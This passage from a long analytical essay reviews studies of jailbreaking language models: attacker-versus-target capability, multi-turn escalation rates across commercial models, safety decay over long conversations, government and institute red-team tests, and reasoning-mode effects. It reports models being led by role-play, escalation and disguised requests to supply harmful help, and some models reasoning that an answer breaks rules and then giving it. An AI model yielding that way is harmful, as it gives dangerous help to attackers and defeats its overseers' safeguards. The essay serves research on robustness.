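| Llama 3.2, 1 → 3 | 18% → 46% | 76% → 83% |
| Vicuna, 7 → 13 | 54% → 44% | 93% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 → 72 | 79% → 94% | 97% → 94% |

Against an equally capable attacker, the larger model does worse in every release but Vicuna. By this measure, refusal erodes when both sides grow.

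Part of this comes from incapacity, however. The weakest attackers often failed to produce a message in the required format, and the researchers counted those attempts as failures. A small target facing an equally small attacker therefore looks safer than it would from its refusals alone. The last column avoids this problem because every target faces the same strong attacker. There, the larger model does slightly better in two releases and worse in four. Small targets may also fail to write anything harmful enough to count, which would also make them look safer.

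These results fit poorly with the idea that the gap governs success. If it did, $b$ would be about the same for every target. The individual fits can't reveal the problem on their own, because each covers a single target whose score never changes. Written out, the formula is

$$\text{logit}(\text{success})=k\,\text{logit}(a)+\big[b-k\,\text{logit}(t)\big]$$

and for one target everything in the brackets is just a constant. A good fit shows that stronger attackers do better against that target. It says nothing about whether the target's own capability protects it, which only a comparison between targets can show. In the table, greater capability gives the larger models little visible protection.

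This result need not contradict the finding of Howe and colleagues that larger Qwen2.5 models maintained their refusals better. They used a different kind of automated attack, and the strongest attacker here succeeds so often against every Qwen2.5 model that size can make little difference.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. Of the 23 individual fits left after excluding the four exceptional models, 19 have a $b$ above zero, and the median across all 23 is 1.23, not −0.79. With that value and the corresponding median $k$ of 1.45, the attacker in the worked example would succeed about 77% of the time against an equal target and 53% against the one at 0.95. Panfilov and colleagues don't explain the difference. The individual fits may come from an earlier stage of the project with fewer attacks, but adding attacks could only have raised the best success rate for each pair. The 31%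 and 11% are best read as an illustration of how the formula works, since both could be far off.

The steep fall in attack success against targets that score above the strongest attacker may also have a cause other than capability. All of these targets are commercial models except Qwen2.5 72B, which is ahead by only a hundredth of a point. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may put more work into safety training than the makers of the downloadable models.

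The researchers also tested the commercial models less thoroughly to save money. They left out the multi-turn attack and one of the single-turn attacks, both of which worked comparatively well against the better-defended targets elsewhere in the study. Some of the apparent resistance could therefore come from an easier test. The study also doesn't show how well commercial models resist multi-turn attacks, which Cisco has tested separately.

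Where the researchers ran the multi-turn attack, it succeeded less often overall than the two best single-turn attacks. They attribute its earlier reputation to its inventors' use of a strong model, GPT-4, as the attacker. The multi-turn attack had only three conversations per behaviour in which to succeed, so this result doesn't refute the coupling hypothesis. But it does mean that a high success rate for escalation may be due as much to a good attacker as to a weakness specific to long conversations.

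### What safety training adds to size

The exceptions among the Llama models suggest that training can matter more than capability, but outsiders can't tell exactly how Meta trained them. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by doing the training themselves. In the 2024 stage of their project, they used Pythia models with 7 million to 1 billion parameters, which share a design and were trained on the same text.

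Each model first learned a task such as spam detection from 2,000 ordinary examples. The researchers then attacked the model, added 200 of the attacked examples to its training data with the correct answers, trained it again, and repeated the process.

After this adversarial training, the effect of size was no longer erratic. Each model resisted attacks better than the next smaller one, with one exception among the smallest models. The larger models also needed fewer rounds to improve, and after 30 rounds they had settled at lower failure rates.

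Larger models were also better at applying what they learned to attacks they hadn't practised on. On film reviews, researchers trained models against one automated attack and then let the attacker search three times as long. After ten rounds of training, the attack still succeeded about half the time against the smaller models. Against the larger models, its success rate had fallen to about half after three rounds and was less than 20% after ten. Training against random strings of text also gave the larger models some protection against a much more effective, guided search, while the smaller models gained little.

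This result is relevant to the explanation that safety training applies to fewer situations than a model's capabilities do. The same safety data may generalize to more situations in a larger model, which would shrink the mismatch as models grow. The evidence is narrow, though, because a model can defend itself against a meaningless string at the end of an email by learning to ignore it, but can't defend itself against a persuasive request for harmful content that way.

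*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern when people attacked Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew. Models without that training, including one that was only instructed to behave well, stayed about as easy to attack at every size. The models are long out of date, but the result agrees with Howe and colleagues that size helps a model resist attacks when training has taught it how to resist them.

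### Who gains as both sides add computing power

The advantage of large models looks smaller when measured in computing power. Suppose a model ten times larger needs only a third as many attacked examples to reach the same robustness. Each example takes about ten times as much computing power to process, so the developer still uses more than three times as much in total. These numbers are invented, but Howe and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

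Which measure matters depends on whether examples of attacks or computing power is scarcer. Examples are scarcer when people have to write the attacks by hand, and a large model learns much more from each one. If a program can generate attacks easily, the limit is computing power, and larger models need more of it to reach the same robustness.

Howe and colleagues found that, for every model they studied, attackers gained more from additional computation than defenders did from additional adversarial training. The researchers still think that larger, adversarially trained models might give defenders the advantage in the long run.

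These two findings are compatible. Extra spending favours the attacker when model size is fixed, but each move to a larger model shifts the balance slightly towards the defender. The attacker's current advantage has been measured, while the projection that defenders will eventually gain the advantage extrapolates beyond those models tested, and from classification tasks to open conversation.

### Will human attackers lose their hold?

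Panfilov and colleagues use their formula to forecast that people will become steadily less able to break models by hand. They fix the human attacker's score at 0.898, assume that future models will score higher, and calculate the attacker's success rate. The predicted rate drops below 1% at a target score of 0.99.

Much of this forecast comes from the choice of scale. The researchers also tried defining the gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores, and that version fitted the existing data marginally better, with an average $R^2$ of 0.66 against 0.64. The two versions diverge at the top of the exam. On the logit scale, a target can pull away from a human without limit as it approaches a perfect score. On the ratio scale, even a perfect target is only

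$$\ln\frac{0.898}{1}\approx-0.11$$

away from the human, about as far as a target at 0.62 is from an attacker at 0.56. Human attackers would then lose some ground and keep most of it. The researchers chose the logit because they expect it to describe very capable models better, and they acknowledge that too few models near the top exist to test this. Existing results therefore can't tell a future in which human attackers almost always fail from one in which they do nearly as well as today.

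An exam in law and physics is also a rough measure of skill at attack, and a rougher one of skill at defence. A person who spends months attacking models gets better at it without learning any more physics. People also reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, whereas the automated attacks started afresh for each behaviour. And a person can use a strong open model as an assistant, so a human attacker's capability isn't fixed at 0.898 or any other value.

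The best evidence on expert human attackers comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. The institute's experts look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of harmful requests. They tested two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

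The UK AI Security Institute attributes this large improvement to added layers of protection: safety training, programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and more work on finding and repairing weaknesses. The monitors are separate from the model, so a system can become harder to break while the model's own refusals stay the same. The improvement therefore may not support the forecast, even though it appears to match it.

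Progress was also uneven. The same model could be much easier to break on requests outside biology, and some recent systems still failed against simple, widely available attacks. The experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The institute also checked whether capability predicts robustness by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks that people devised in a public competition. The $R^2$ was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

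This is far below the 0.83 that Panfilov and colleagues found, but the institute's attacks came from people, while theirs came from models that mostly scored lower than the commercial targets. If the competition covered only leading models, their capabilities would also have been closer together, which makes any correlation harder to see. The 0.83 also leaves out four awkward models, while the institute's figure involves no such exclusion. The lower figure is more relevant to whether the next commercial model will withstand human attackers.

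Greater capability can make a system easier to attack. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a capable model may understand a language or an encoding that a weaker monitoring program can't read. The risk then depends on the gap in capability between the model and its monitor, which widens if the developer improves only the model.

Tests from 2026 show that people can still get past a model's refusals. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that these included multi-turn tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented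 the institute from checking the final version.

The six hours in this test and the seven in the earlier one don't show a trend, because one test concerns cyberattacks and the other biology. The result also doesn't refute the capability-gap curve, which describes 25 automated attempts at each request. An expert with six hours can make far more attempts, and has to find a universal jailbreak only once.

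*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the same thing by how much money an attacker would need to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. Four models are too few to show a trend, but a difference this large among leading models is easier to explain by their developers' spending on safeguards than by the models' capabilities.

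## Refusal over a whole conversation in 15 commercial models

Panfilov and colleagues left out the multi-turn attack when they tested commercial models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) fills part of that gap by measuring how often attacks succeed in single messages and in conversations, across 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection.

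Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in all. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with a high success rate, and many used a manipulation such as impersonation or paraphrase rather than a plain harmful request. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt its messages during the conversation. Cisco counts 6,986 of these attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model.

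For most of the models with published figures for both tests, attacks succeeded far more often over several turns than in a single turn. The success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 18% to 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Multi-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 16.2% of the time, while the single-turn rates for all five Claude models were between 2.2% and 3.6%.

Amazon's Nova models, by contrast, were more vulnerable to single-turn attacks than to multi-turn ones. Single-turn attacks on Nova Micro succeeded 64.9% of the time, the highest rate in the study, but multi-turn attacks succeeded only 30.9% of the time. About a third of single-turn attacks on Nova 2 Lite succeeded, but only 7.9% of multi-turn attacks did, the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models.

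Conley and Chang conclude that a model's single-turn rate is a poor guide to how well it will resist attacks over a conversation, which is clearly right for ranking these 15 models. They also write in their subtitle that closed models "collapse" under repeated pressure, but that describes only two of the 15. More than half of the multi-turn attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning switched off.

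Cisco tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that companies add to finished products. It also picked difficult prompts, so the rates aren't estimates of how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

### Worn down, or asked more often?

GPT-5.4's rate could rise ninefold without the model weakening, because a conversation gives an attacker several chances. If each try succeeds independently with probability $s$, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is $1-(1-s)^n$. A model that gives in to 3% of single requests would therefore give in to about 14% of attackers who ask five times.

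To apply the formula to Cisco's results, we need to know how many tries one scored attack contains, which Conley and Chang don't report. They report an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation, but this isn't a count of turns, because they define a multi-turn attack as an attempt that itself runs over several turns. Their success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, not of conversations.

It is also unclear what Cisco means by a "conversation". The study compares five main strategies, and in most categories of harm each model faced five attacks, so a "conversation" may be one harmful goal that the attacker pursued with about five strategies. But the success labels apply to individual records of an attacker's message and the response, which suggests a different meaning. If Cisco counts each record as an attack, the multi-turn rate is already a rate per try, and extra tries can't explain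 why it is higher.

Suppose that an attack does contain several tries. We can then turn the formula round and ask how many independent tries would lift the single-turn rate $s$ to the observed multi-turn rate $m$:

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-m)}{\ln(1-s)}$$

The table gives the answer for nine models, along with the rate that exactly five tries would produce. Five is only an illustration.

| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Rate expected from five tries | Tries needed to match |
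|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 10% | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2–3.6% | 16.2% | 10–17% | 4.8–8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 22% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 63% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 88% | 5.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 88% | 0.2 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | 99% | 0.3 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% | 0.4 |

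Five or six tries would produce close to the observed failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok, so persistence alone could explain their results if an attack really contained that many. GPT-5.4 would need about ten. If attacks on it contained five tries, it failed almost twice as often as repeated asking predicts, which would suggest that something else in the conversation helped the attacker.

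If each try in a conversation were as effective as a single-turn prompt, the multi-turn success rate would be at least as high as the single-turn rate, because every conversation contains at least one try. For all three Nova models, it is less than half the single-turn rate. Grok and Nova 2 Lite had almost the same single-turn rate, but multi-turn attacks succeeded 88% of the time against Grok and 8% against Nova 2 Lite, so the same number of tries can't explain both results.

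The most likely reason is that the two tests use different requests. Conley and Chang don't say that the same harmful goals appear in both. Among the single-turn prompts, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates. In the multi-turn test, success rates ranged from 4% for bomb threats to 61% for requests about murder. A model that often complies with requests for profanity but usually refuses requests about violence could do badly on the single-turn test and well on the multi-turn one. The attacks also start differently, since a single prompt has to contain the whole manipulation while a conversation can begin harmlessly.

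This also makes the comparison unreliable for the other models. If the goals differ, part of GPT-5.4's rise from 2.7% to 24.7% may come from a harder set of requests, and the close match for Claude Opus 4.5 may be a coincidence.

### Why the formula sets a ceiling

Even with identical requests, the formula would overstate how much repetition helps an attacker, because it treats every request as equally likely to succeed when some are much easier than others. Suppose a model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80. Its single-turn rate of 20% would stay the same however often the attacker asked, but the formula predicts 67% after five tries.

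Repeating the same attack therefore succeeds at most at the rate the formula gives, and usually less often. If attacks on a model reach that rate, they probably involved something more than repetition. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok appear to match the formula for five tries. If Cisco had used five tries and the same requests, this match would slightly suggest that its attacks did more than repeat.

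Later attempts may work better because the attacker learns from refusals. A refusal often explains what the model objected to, so the attacker can revise the next message to avoid that objection, even if the model is no more willing to comply than before. Alternatively, as Failure-First suggests, earlier exchanges may make the model itself more willing.

Errors by the judge can also make the measured failure rate rise over a conversation. Conley and Chang take their success labels from Cisco's existing evaluation process without rechecking them, and give no error rate. If all of Claude Opus 4.5's apparent single-turn failures were false alarms, a judge with the same error rate that checked five replies separately in each conversation would wrongly flag about 10% of conversations, nearly all of the observed 11.2%. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is a serious possibility for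 the models with the lowest rates.

To separate these explanations, one could measure how often the model fails at each turn, counting only conversations where it has not yet failed. If repetition alone explains the failures, this rate stays constant. It falls if some requests are easy and others nearly impossible, because the easy ones succeed first. It rises if the attacker is learning or the model's resistance is weakening. Cisco includes turn depth as a dimension of its evaluation, but its report breaks down the results by strategy and topic instead.

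The success rates by strategy bear on the coupling hypothesis. Across the 15 models, gradual escalation succeeded in 20% of attacks, the lowest rate of the five strategies, and role-play succeeded in 30%, the highest. If conversations were dangerous mainly because coherent models follow a slow drift towards harm, we would expect escalation to do better, though Cisco may have carried it out less skilfully. The choice of strategy mattered much less than the choice of model. Within every strategy, the success rates for the most and least exposed models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

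### Safety from the first reply to the fifty-first

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) comes closer to answering the question by measuring each reply separately. It tested three downloadable models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. A second copy of the model being tested played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, so the attacker was as capable as the target. The attacker did not use tricks such as encoded text or personas.

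The attacks had only two goals, one about specialised medical advice and the other about building weapons. A separate program, Meta's Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Unlike in most attacks, the conversation continued after the model had complied.

In the shorter experiment, the model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the attacker wrote two follow-ups to each, and so on until turn 11, producing a tree of 2,048 complete conversations. Salmani and Lewis repeated it with ten random seeds, starting values that change the models' random choices. Trees grow too fast to extend much further, so for the longer experiment they followed 50 unbranched conversations to turn 101 for each of 50 seeds, or 2,500 conversations per model and goal.

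The paper's turn count includes both sides' messages, so turns 1, 11 and 101 are the model's first, sixth and fifty-first replies. For each of these turns, the table shows the share of replies that the judge rated safe.

| Model and goal | Turn 1 | Turn 11 | Turn 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
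| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In all six cases, the share of safe replies was lower at turn 101 than at turn 1. These are rates per reply, so a longer conversation doesn't raise the failure rate just by adding chances to fail. If a model had the same chance of refusing at every turn, the share would stay the same.

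Most of the decline in the safe share came early. Averaged over the six cases, the share fell by about 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by another 19 over the next 45. Most existing tests are short. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares five multi-turn benchmarks, four of which stop at ten turns or fewer. Such tests should catch most of the decline, though they would still miss part of it.

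Does the decline mean that the models were worn down? Not necessarily, because a model that gives in once may keep complying. Suppose it has a fixed chance $h$ of giving in at each reply and never goes back to refusing. The share of safe replies at the $k$-th reply is then

$$(1-h)^k$$

With $h$ at 15%, this gives 85% at the first reply and 38% at the sixth, the same figures as for Gemma on the medical goal. So repeated chances to fail and a lasting effect of the first failure can produce a steep decline, even if resistance does not gradually weaken beforehand.

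That account fails elsewhere in the table. In four of the six cases, the judge called every first reply safe but 39–57% of sixth replies unsafe. A chance of giving in that stayed at or near zero couldn't produce this, so it must have risen after the conversation began. Each first-turn figure in the shorter experiment rests on only 20 replies, so any one of these cases could be luck, but it is very unlikely that all four are.

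Under the fixed-chance account, practically no replies would be safe by turn 101, but between 15% and 44% still were. Some conversations must have stayed safe throughout, or some models must have returned to refusing after an unsafe reply. Published figures on how often models recover after their first unsafe reply would show which, and Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations measure recovery.

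Salmani and Lewis tried to rule out the attacker as the cause by applying the same judge to its messages. The share of attacker messages rated safe generally rose over the conversation, to around half or more for much of the time after turns 30–40, while the target's replies kept getting worse. Explicitly harmful wording in the latest message therefore can't explain the decline. They suggest that a model's earlier concessions, which remain in its context, may make the next one more likely.

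The suggestion is plausible, but a message that a judge would call harmless can still obtain harmful content. Once a model has started to help, "and what comes next?" is enough to get more of it. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this, and say that their experiment doesn't separate the effects of length, repetition and earlier replies. Separating them would require editing the conversations, for instance by replacing the model's compliant replies with refusals and then sending the same next message.

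The choice of judge may matter more here than in shorter tests, because a program that reads a reply together with 50 earlier exchanges about weapons may be more likely to call the reply unsafe. The line between safe and unsafe medical advice is also unclear, and another judge might accept some of the answers that Llama Guard rejected. Two goals are too few to show how common the pattern is across harmful requests. Still, three models from three developers changed in the same direction, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one model.

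Llama 3.2 3B is the small model that resisted about 90% of escalation attempts in the Failure-First experiment. Here, against an attacker no more capable than itself, it gave unsafe replies 57% of the time on the medical goal by its sixth reply, and 39% on the weapons goal. The two experiments used different requests, judges and measures, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But Llama is evidently capable enough to be influenced by a conversation. Failure-First used a fixed script that ignored the model's replies, and this now seems a better explanation for at least part of Llama's apparent resistance in that experiment.

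### Government investigators and finished products

Neither study tested products as the public uses them, with whatever filters and account monitoring the companies add. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four such products in spring 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It published the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Investigators posed as users seeking help with a mass-casualty attack or an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario.

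All four chatbots' safeguards responded at some point, for example with refusals. The investigators got round them with common techniques, which included gradual escalation, role-play and disguised requests, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). Within 12 hours of testing, each chatbot had supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

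This is good evidence that a determined person could get past the safeguards of finished products in 2026, but it doesn't measure how easily. GAO tested each chatbot once, and MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and no basis for comparing the four. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. GAO did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, so the tests don't establish how much the chatbots added.

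The tests also don't show whether the chatbots' refusals weakened as the conversations went on. The twelve-hour limit applied to the investigators' time, which they could have spent on a few long conversations or many short ones.

OpenAI later sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, though nobody outside the company had verified this. Even if the result is accurate, the test favours the new model because the investigators had chosen those messages to get past an older system, and a real attacker whom Astra refused would try something else.

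### Smaller and larger models from the same company

None of these studies varied capability while keeping everything else the same. The closest substitute is to compare models from the same company, and Cisco's figures allow three such comparisons.

The results for OpenAI's models fit the coupling hypothesis. Multi-turn attacks succeeded against the full GPT-5.4 in 24.7% of cases, about twice as often as against the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (12.2%) and GPT-5.4 Nano (12.6%). With about 466 attacks on each model, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models don't follow this pattern, since their rates were equal within the margin of error, at 13.5% for Haiku (the smallest), 13.0% for Sonnet and 11.2% for Opus (the largest). Amazon's Nova Micro and Nova Lite also had about equal rates.

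A company's more capable model may be much easier to defeat in conversation than its less capable one, or no easier. This is enough to reject a general rule that safety erodes as capability grows, at least across the sizes that companies sell. It doesn't rule out that capability tends to erode refusal and that Anthropic's training counteracts this. The gap between OpenAI's models may also have another cause, such as different safety training for the small models or their limited ability to produce content that the judge would count as harmful.

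Results across successive releases are equally mixed. Nova 2 Lite did far better than Nova Lite in conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat worse than Opus 4.5.

The three models in the long-conversation study range from 3 to 26 billion parameters, and the smallest resisted best on the weapons goal but not on the medical one. Three models from three developers are too few to show a trend with size. Each model also attacked itself, so Gemma and Llama faced different attackers, and a larger model's lower score might reflect either a weaker defence or a better attack.

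Conley and Chang cite an earlier analysis by Ren and colleagues that gives a reason to expect single-turn and multi-turn results to diverge as models improve. It found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including tests of resistance to fixed attacks, rise closely with general capability, while resistance to attacks that adapt is much more weakly related to it. If that still holds, each generation could look safer on single prompts while improving little in conversation, and a company that reports only single-turn results would overstate its progress on safety.

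OpenAI's models would be the best place to look for the cause. If the full GPT-5.4 resists as well as Mini and Nano in the first few messages and falls behind them only later, its greater ability to follow a conversation becomes a serious candidate. If it fails more often from the start, the difference has little to do with resistance weakening over the conversation.

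## The same model with reasoning switched on and off

GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions differ in size and perhaps in safety training, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters. Models with a reasoning mode allow a tighter comparison, because the developer and model family stay the same while reasoning makes the model better at hard problems. Failure-First also suggested that reasoning itself contributed to DeepSeek-R1's weakness. If so, switching reasoning on should make a model easier to wear down over a conversation.

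Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is the closest available test of the coupling hypothesis, but several other things can change along with the reasoning. A developer may train the two modes separately and give one more safety training, or run different filters on each. Reasoning also produces more text, which gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. And the hypothesis is about coherence over many turns, which reasoning may not improve as much as it improves mathematics.

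### Grok and Kimi

Conley and Chang ran the same evaluation on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time without reasoning and 43.5% with it, a gap too large to be due to chance. The success rate of single-turn attacks fell much less, from 34.2% to 24.0%.

Reasoning therefore seems to have helped Grok most in conversation, where the coupling hypothesis predicts it should hurt. A rough calculation, which treats a conversation as five independent tries at the single-turn rate, matched Grok's multi-turn rate without reasoning. With reasoning, the same calculation predicts about 75%, far above the observed rate. Even with reasoning on, Grok still had the third-highest multi-turn rate of the 15 models.

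Conley and Chang say only that the drop is "associated with" the reasoning setting, and they don't report how xAI trained the two modes. Someone outside xAI can't tell whether the setting makes one model reason or sends the request to a different model.

The same doubt applies to the drop from 97% to 42% in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, which compared Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 with Kimi K2 Thinking and listed them as separate models.

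### Turning reasoning up by degrees

A researcher can avoid the problem of separately trained modes by leaving reasoning on and varying how much the model reasons. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI did this with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They gave the models no special training against the attacks.

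Most of the tasks had a clear right answer, such as an arithmetic problem with added text meant to make the model output a different number. On these tasks, attacks generally succeeded less often as reasoning time grew, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. Instructions planted in web pages also lost most of their effect.

One attack was an exception at the lowest levels of reasoning. It tried to make the model multiply every correct answer by seven, and a little more reasoning at first helped it succeed. Zaremba and colleagues think the model initially did too little reasoning to follow the pattern the attacker wanted. This is a small but real case of incapacity protecting a model, which is possible under the coupling hypothesis. With still more reasoning, the attack's success rate fell towards zero.

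The best evidence on refusal comes from a test in which 40 people tried to get forbidden content out of o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, so the chance that any one attempt worked fell from about 9% to about 4%. At the three levels in between, they needed 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, in no consistent order. When the researchers tried each successful prompt at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The improvement is useful but much smaller than the fall towards zero on arithmetic.

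Extra reasoning did little against an automated attacker that could reword a harmful request up to 25 times. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. Once the attacker has removed any sign of bad intent, OpenAI's rules may allow the model to answer the new request, even though the grader still counts the answer as harmful. That is a fair complaint about the grader, but the person who wanted the information may get it either way. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case, but it can't make up for a rule that doesn't cover the case.

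An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. One such attack worked considerably better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, so a defence that depends on reasoning may fail if an attacker can shorten that reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split between tasks in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. QwQ-32B, whose prompt explicitly told it to ignore planted instructions, ignored about 35% of them at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. Refusal of harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3 8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

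This makes the Grok result harder to explain by reasoning alone. If longer reasoning were enough to strengthen refusals, Wu and colleagues should have seen some sign of it. Perhaps reasoning helps more in a conversation, where the model can notice what the user is working towards, than on a single request. Or perhaps xAI gave the reasoning mode better safety training.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite trend when they judged the reasoning text instead of the final answer, with safety on harmful requests falling by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning grew longer. Each additional step is another chance to write something harmful, so the risk accumulates as it does over repeated attempts. Anyone running an open model can read the reasoning. Companies often hide it, but the risk remains if the model can use tools while it reasons or if an attacker extracts the hidden text.

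*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) may explain such mixed results. It argues that reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, because training on attacks has taught them to apply safety instructions to similar material. Model size didn't explain the pattern. Grok doesn't fit this account well. Without reasoning, it had the highest multi-turn failure rate of Cisco's 15 models, so reasoning should have helped it little, but it improved by 45 points. Separate safety training for the reasoning mode could explain this.

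### Where reasoning made answers riskier

Each of Alibaba's Qwen3 models can either reason before answering or answer directly, which makes them better suited to this comparison than Grok. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two modes on 1,128 harmful requests. Reasoning made answers riskier in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion), but in mid-sized models it made answers safer and refusals more common.

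With reasoning switched on, safety also improved with model size at first and then got worse. The middle column of the table shows a language model's rating of how harmful the answers were, where 100 is the most harmful.

| Qwen3 size (billions of parameters) | Risk rating of answers | Answers with no explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65 | 99% |
| 1.7 | 29 | 95% |
| 4 | 11 | 54% |
| 8 | 10 | 70% |
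| 14 | 6 | 59% |
| 30 | 3 | 30% |
| 32 | 4 | 46% |
| 235 | 21 | 80% |

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to an "always-help" tendency. In its reasoning, the largest model often treated a malicious request as if it had a legitimate experimental or theoretical purpose, and then answered it. This resembles Failure-First's idea that a capable model can reason its way to a harmful answer.

But the reversal depends on one model. In the DeepSeek-R1 series, the largest model (671 billion parameters) was the safest, with a risk rating of 23, compared with 68 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. So there is no general size at which reasoning becomes dangerous, and something in the training of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 may explain its result. Gao and colleagues also used single requests, so their study can't show how safe either mode remains in a long conversation.

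Their results on recognising harm are more encouraging than Wedd's. Across the 19 models they tested, those whose reasoning more often identified a harmful intent early also gave less risky answers (rank correlation about −0.95). This correlation could simply mean that well-trained models do both. On requests about hacking and privacy, however, models often identified the intent and still gave the most usable answers of any category, which looks much closer to Wedd's results.

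Gema and colleagues, who found that accuracy sometimes fell with longer reasoning, also compared answers with and without reasoning on questions about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct or change it. Several models gave fewer of the desired answers with reasoning on, but the share stayed roughly level as the reasoning grew longer. A test at several reasoning lengths would not show this drop unless it included a setting with reasoning off. Like the question about being switched off, these questions measure only what a model states about itself.

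In one study, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Reasoning could make a model easier to mislead in the same way, by leading it to give weight to the many irrelevant details in an escalating conversation. However, the researchers did not test this on harmful requests, and adding examples of students with their real grades largely corrected the mistake.

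Kasu, Lukas and Poppi studied 450 conversations with three small reasoning models in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*. In some replies, a model noted in its reasoning that an answer would break the rules, then gave the answer anyway. A model could also settle on an unsafe output and repeat it for the rest of the conversation. All three models were reasoning throughout, so the results don't show that reasoning caused these failures.

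### Nine reasoning models under pressure to change a right answer

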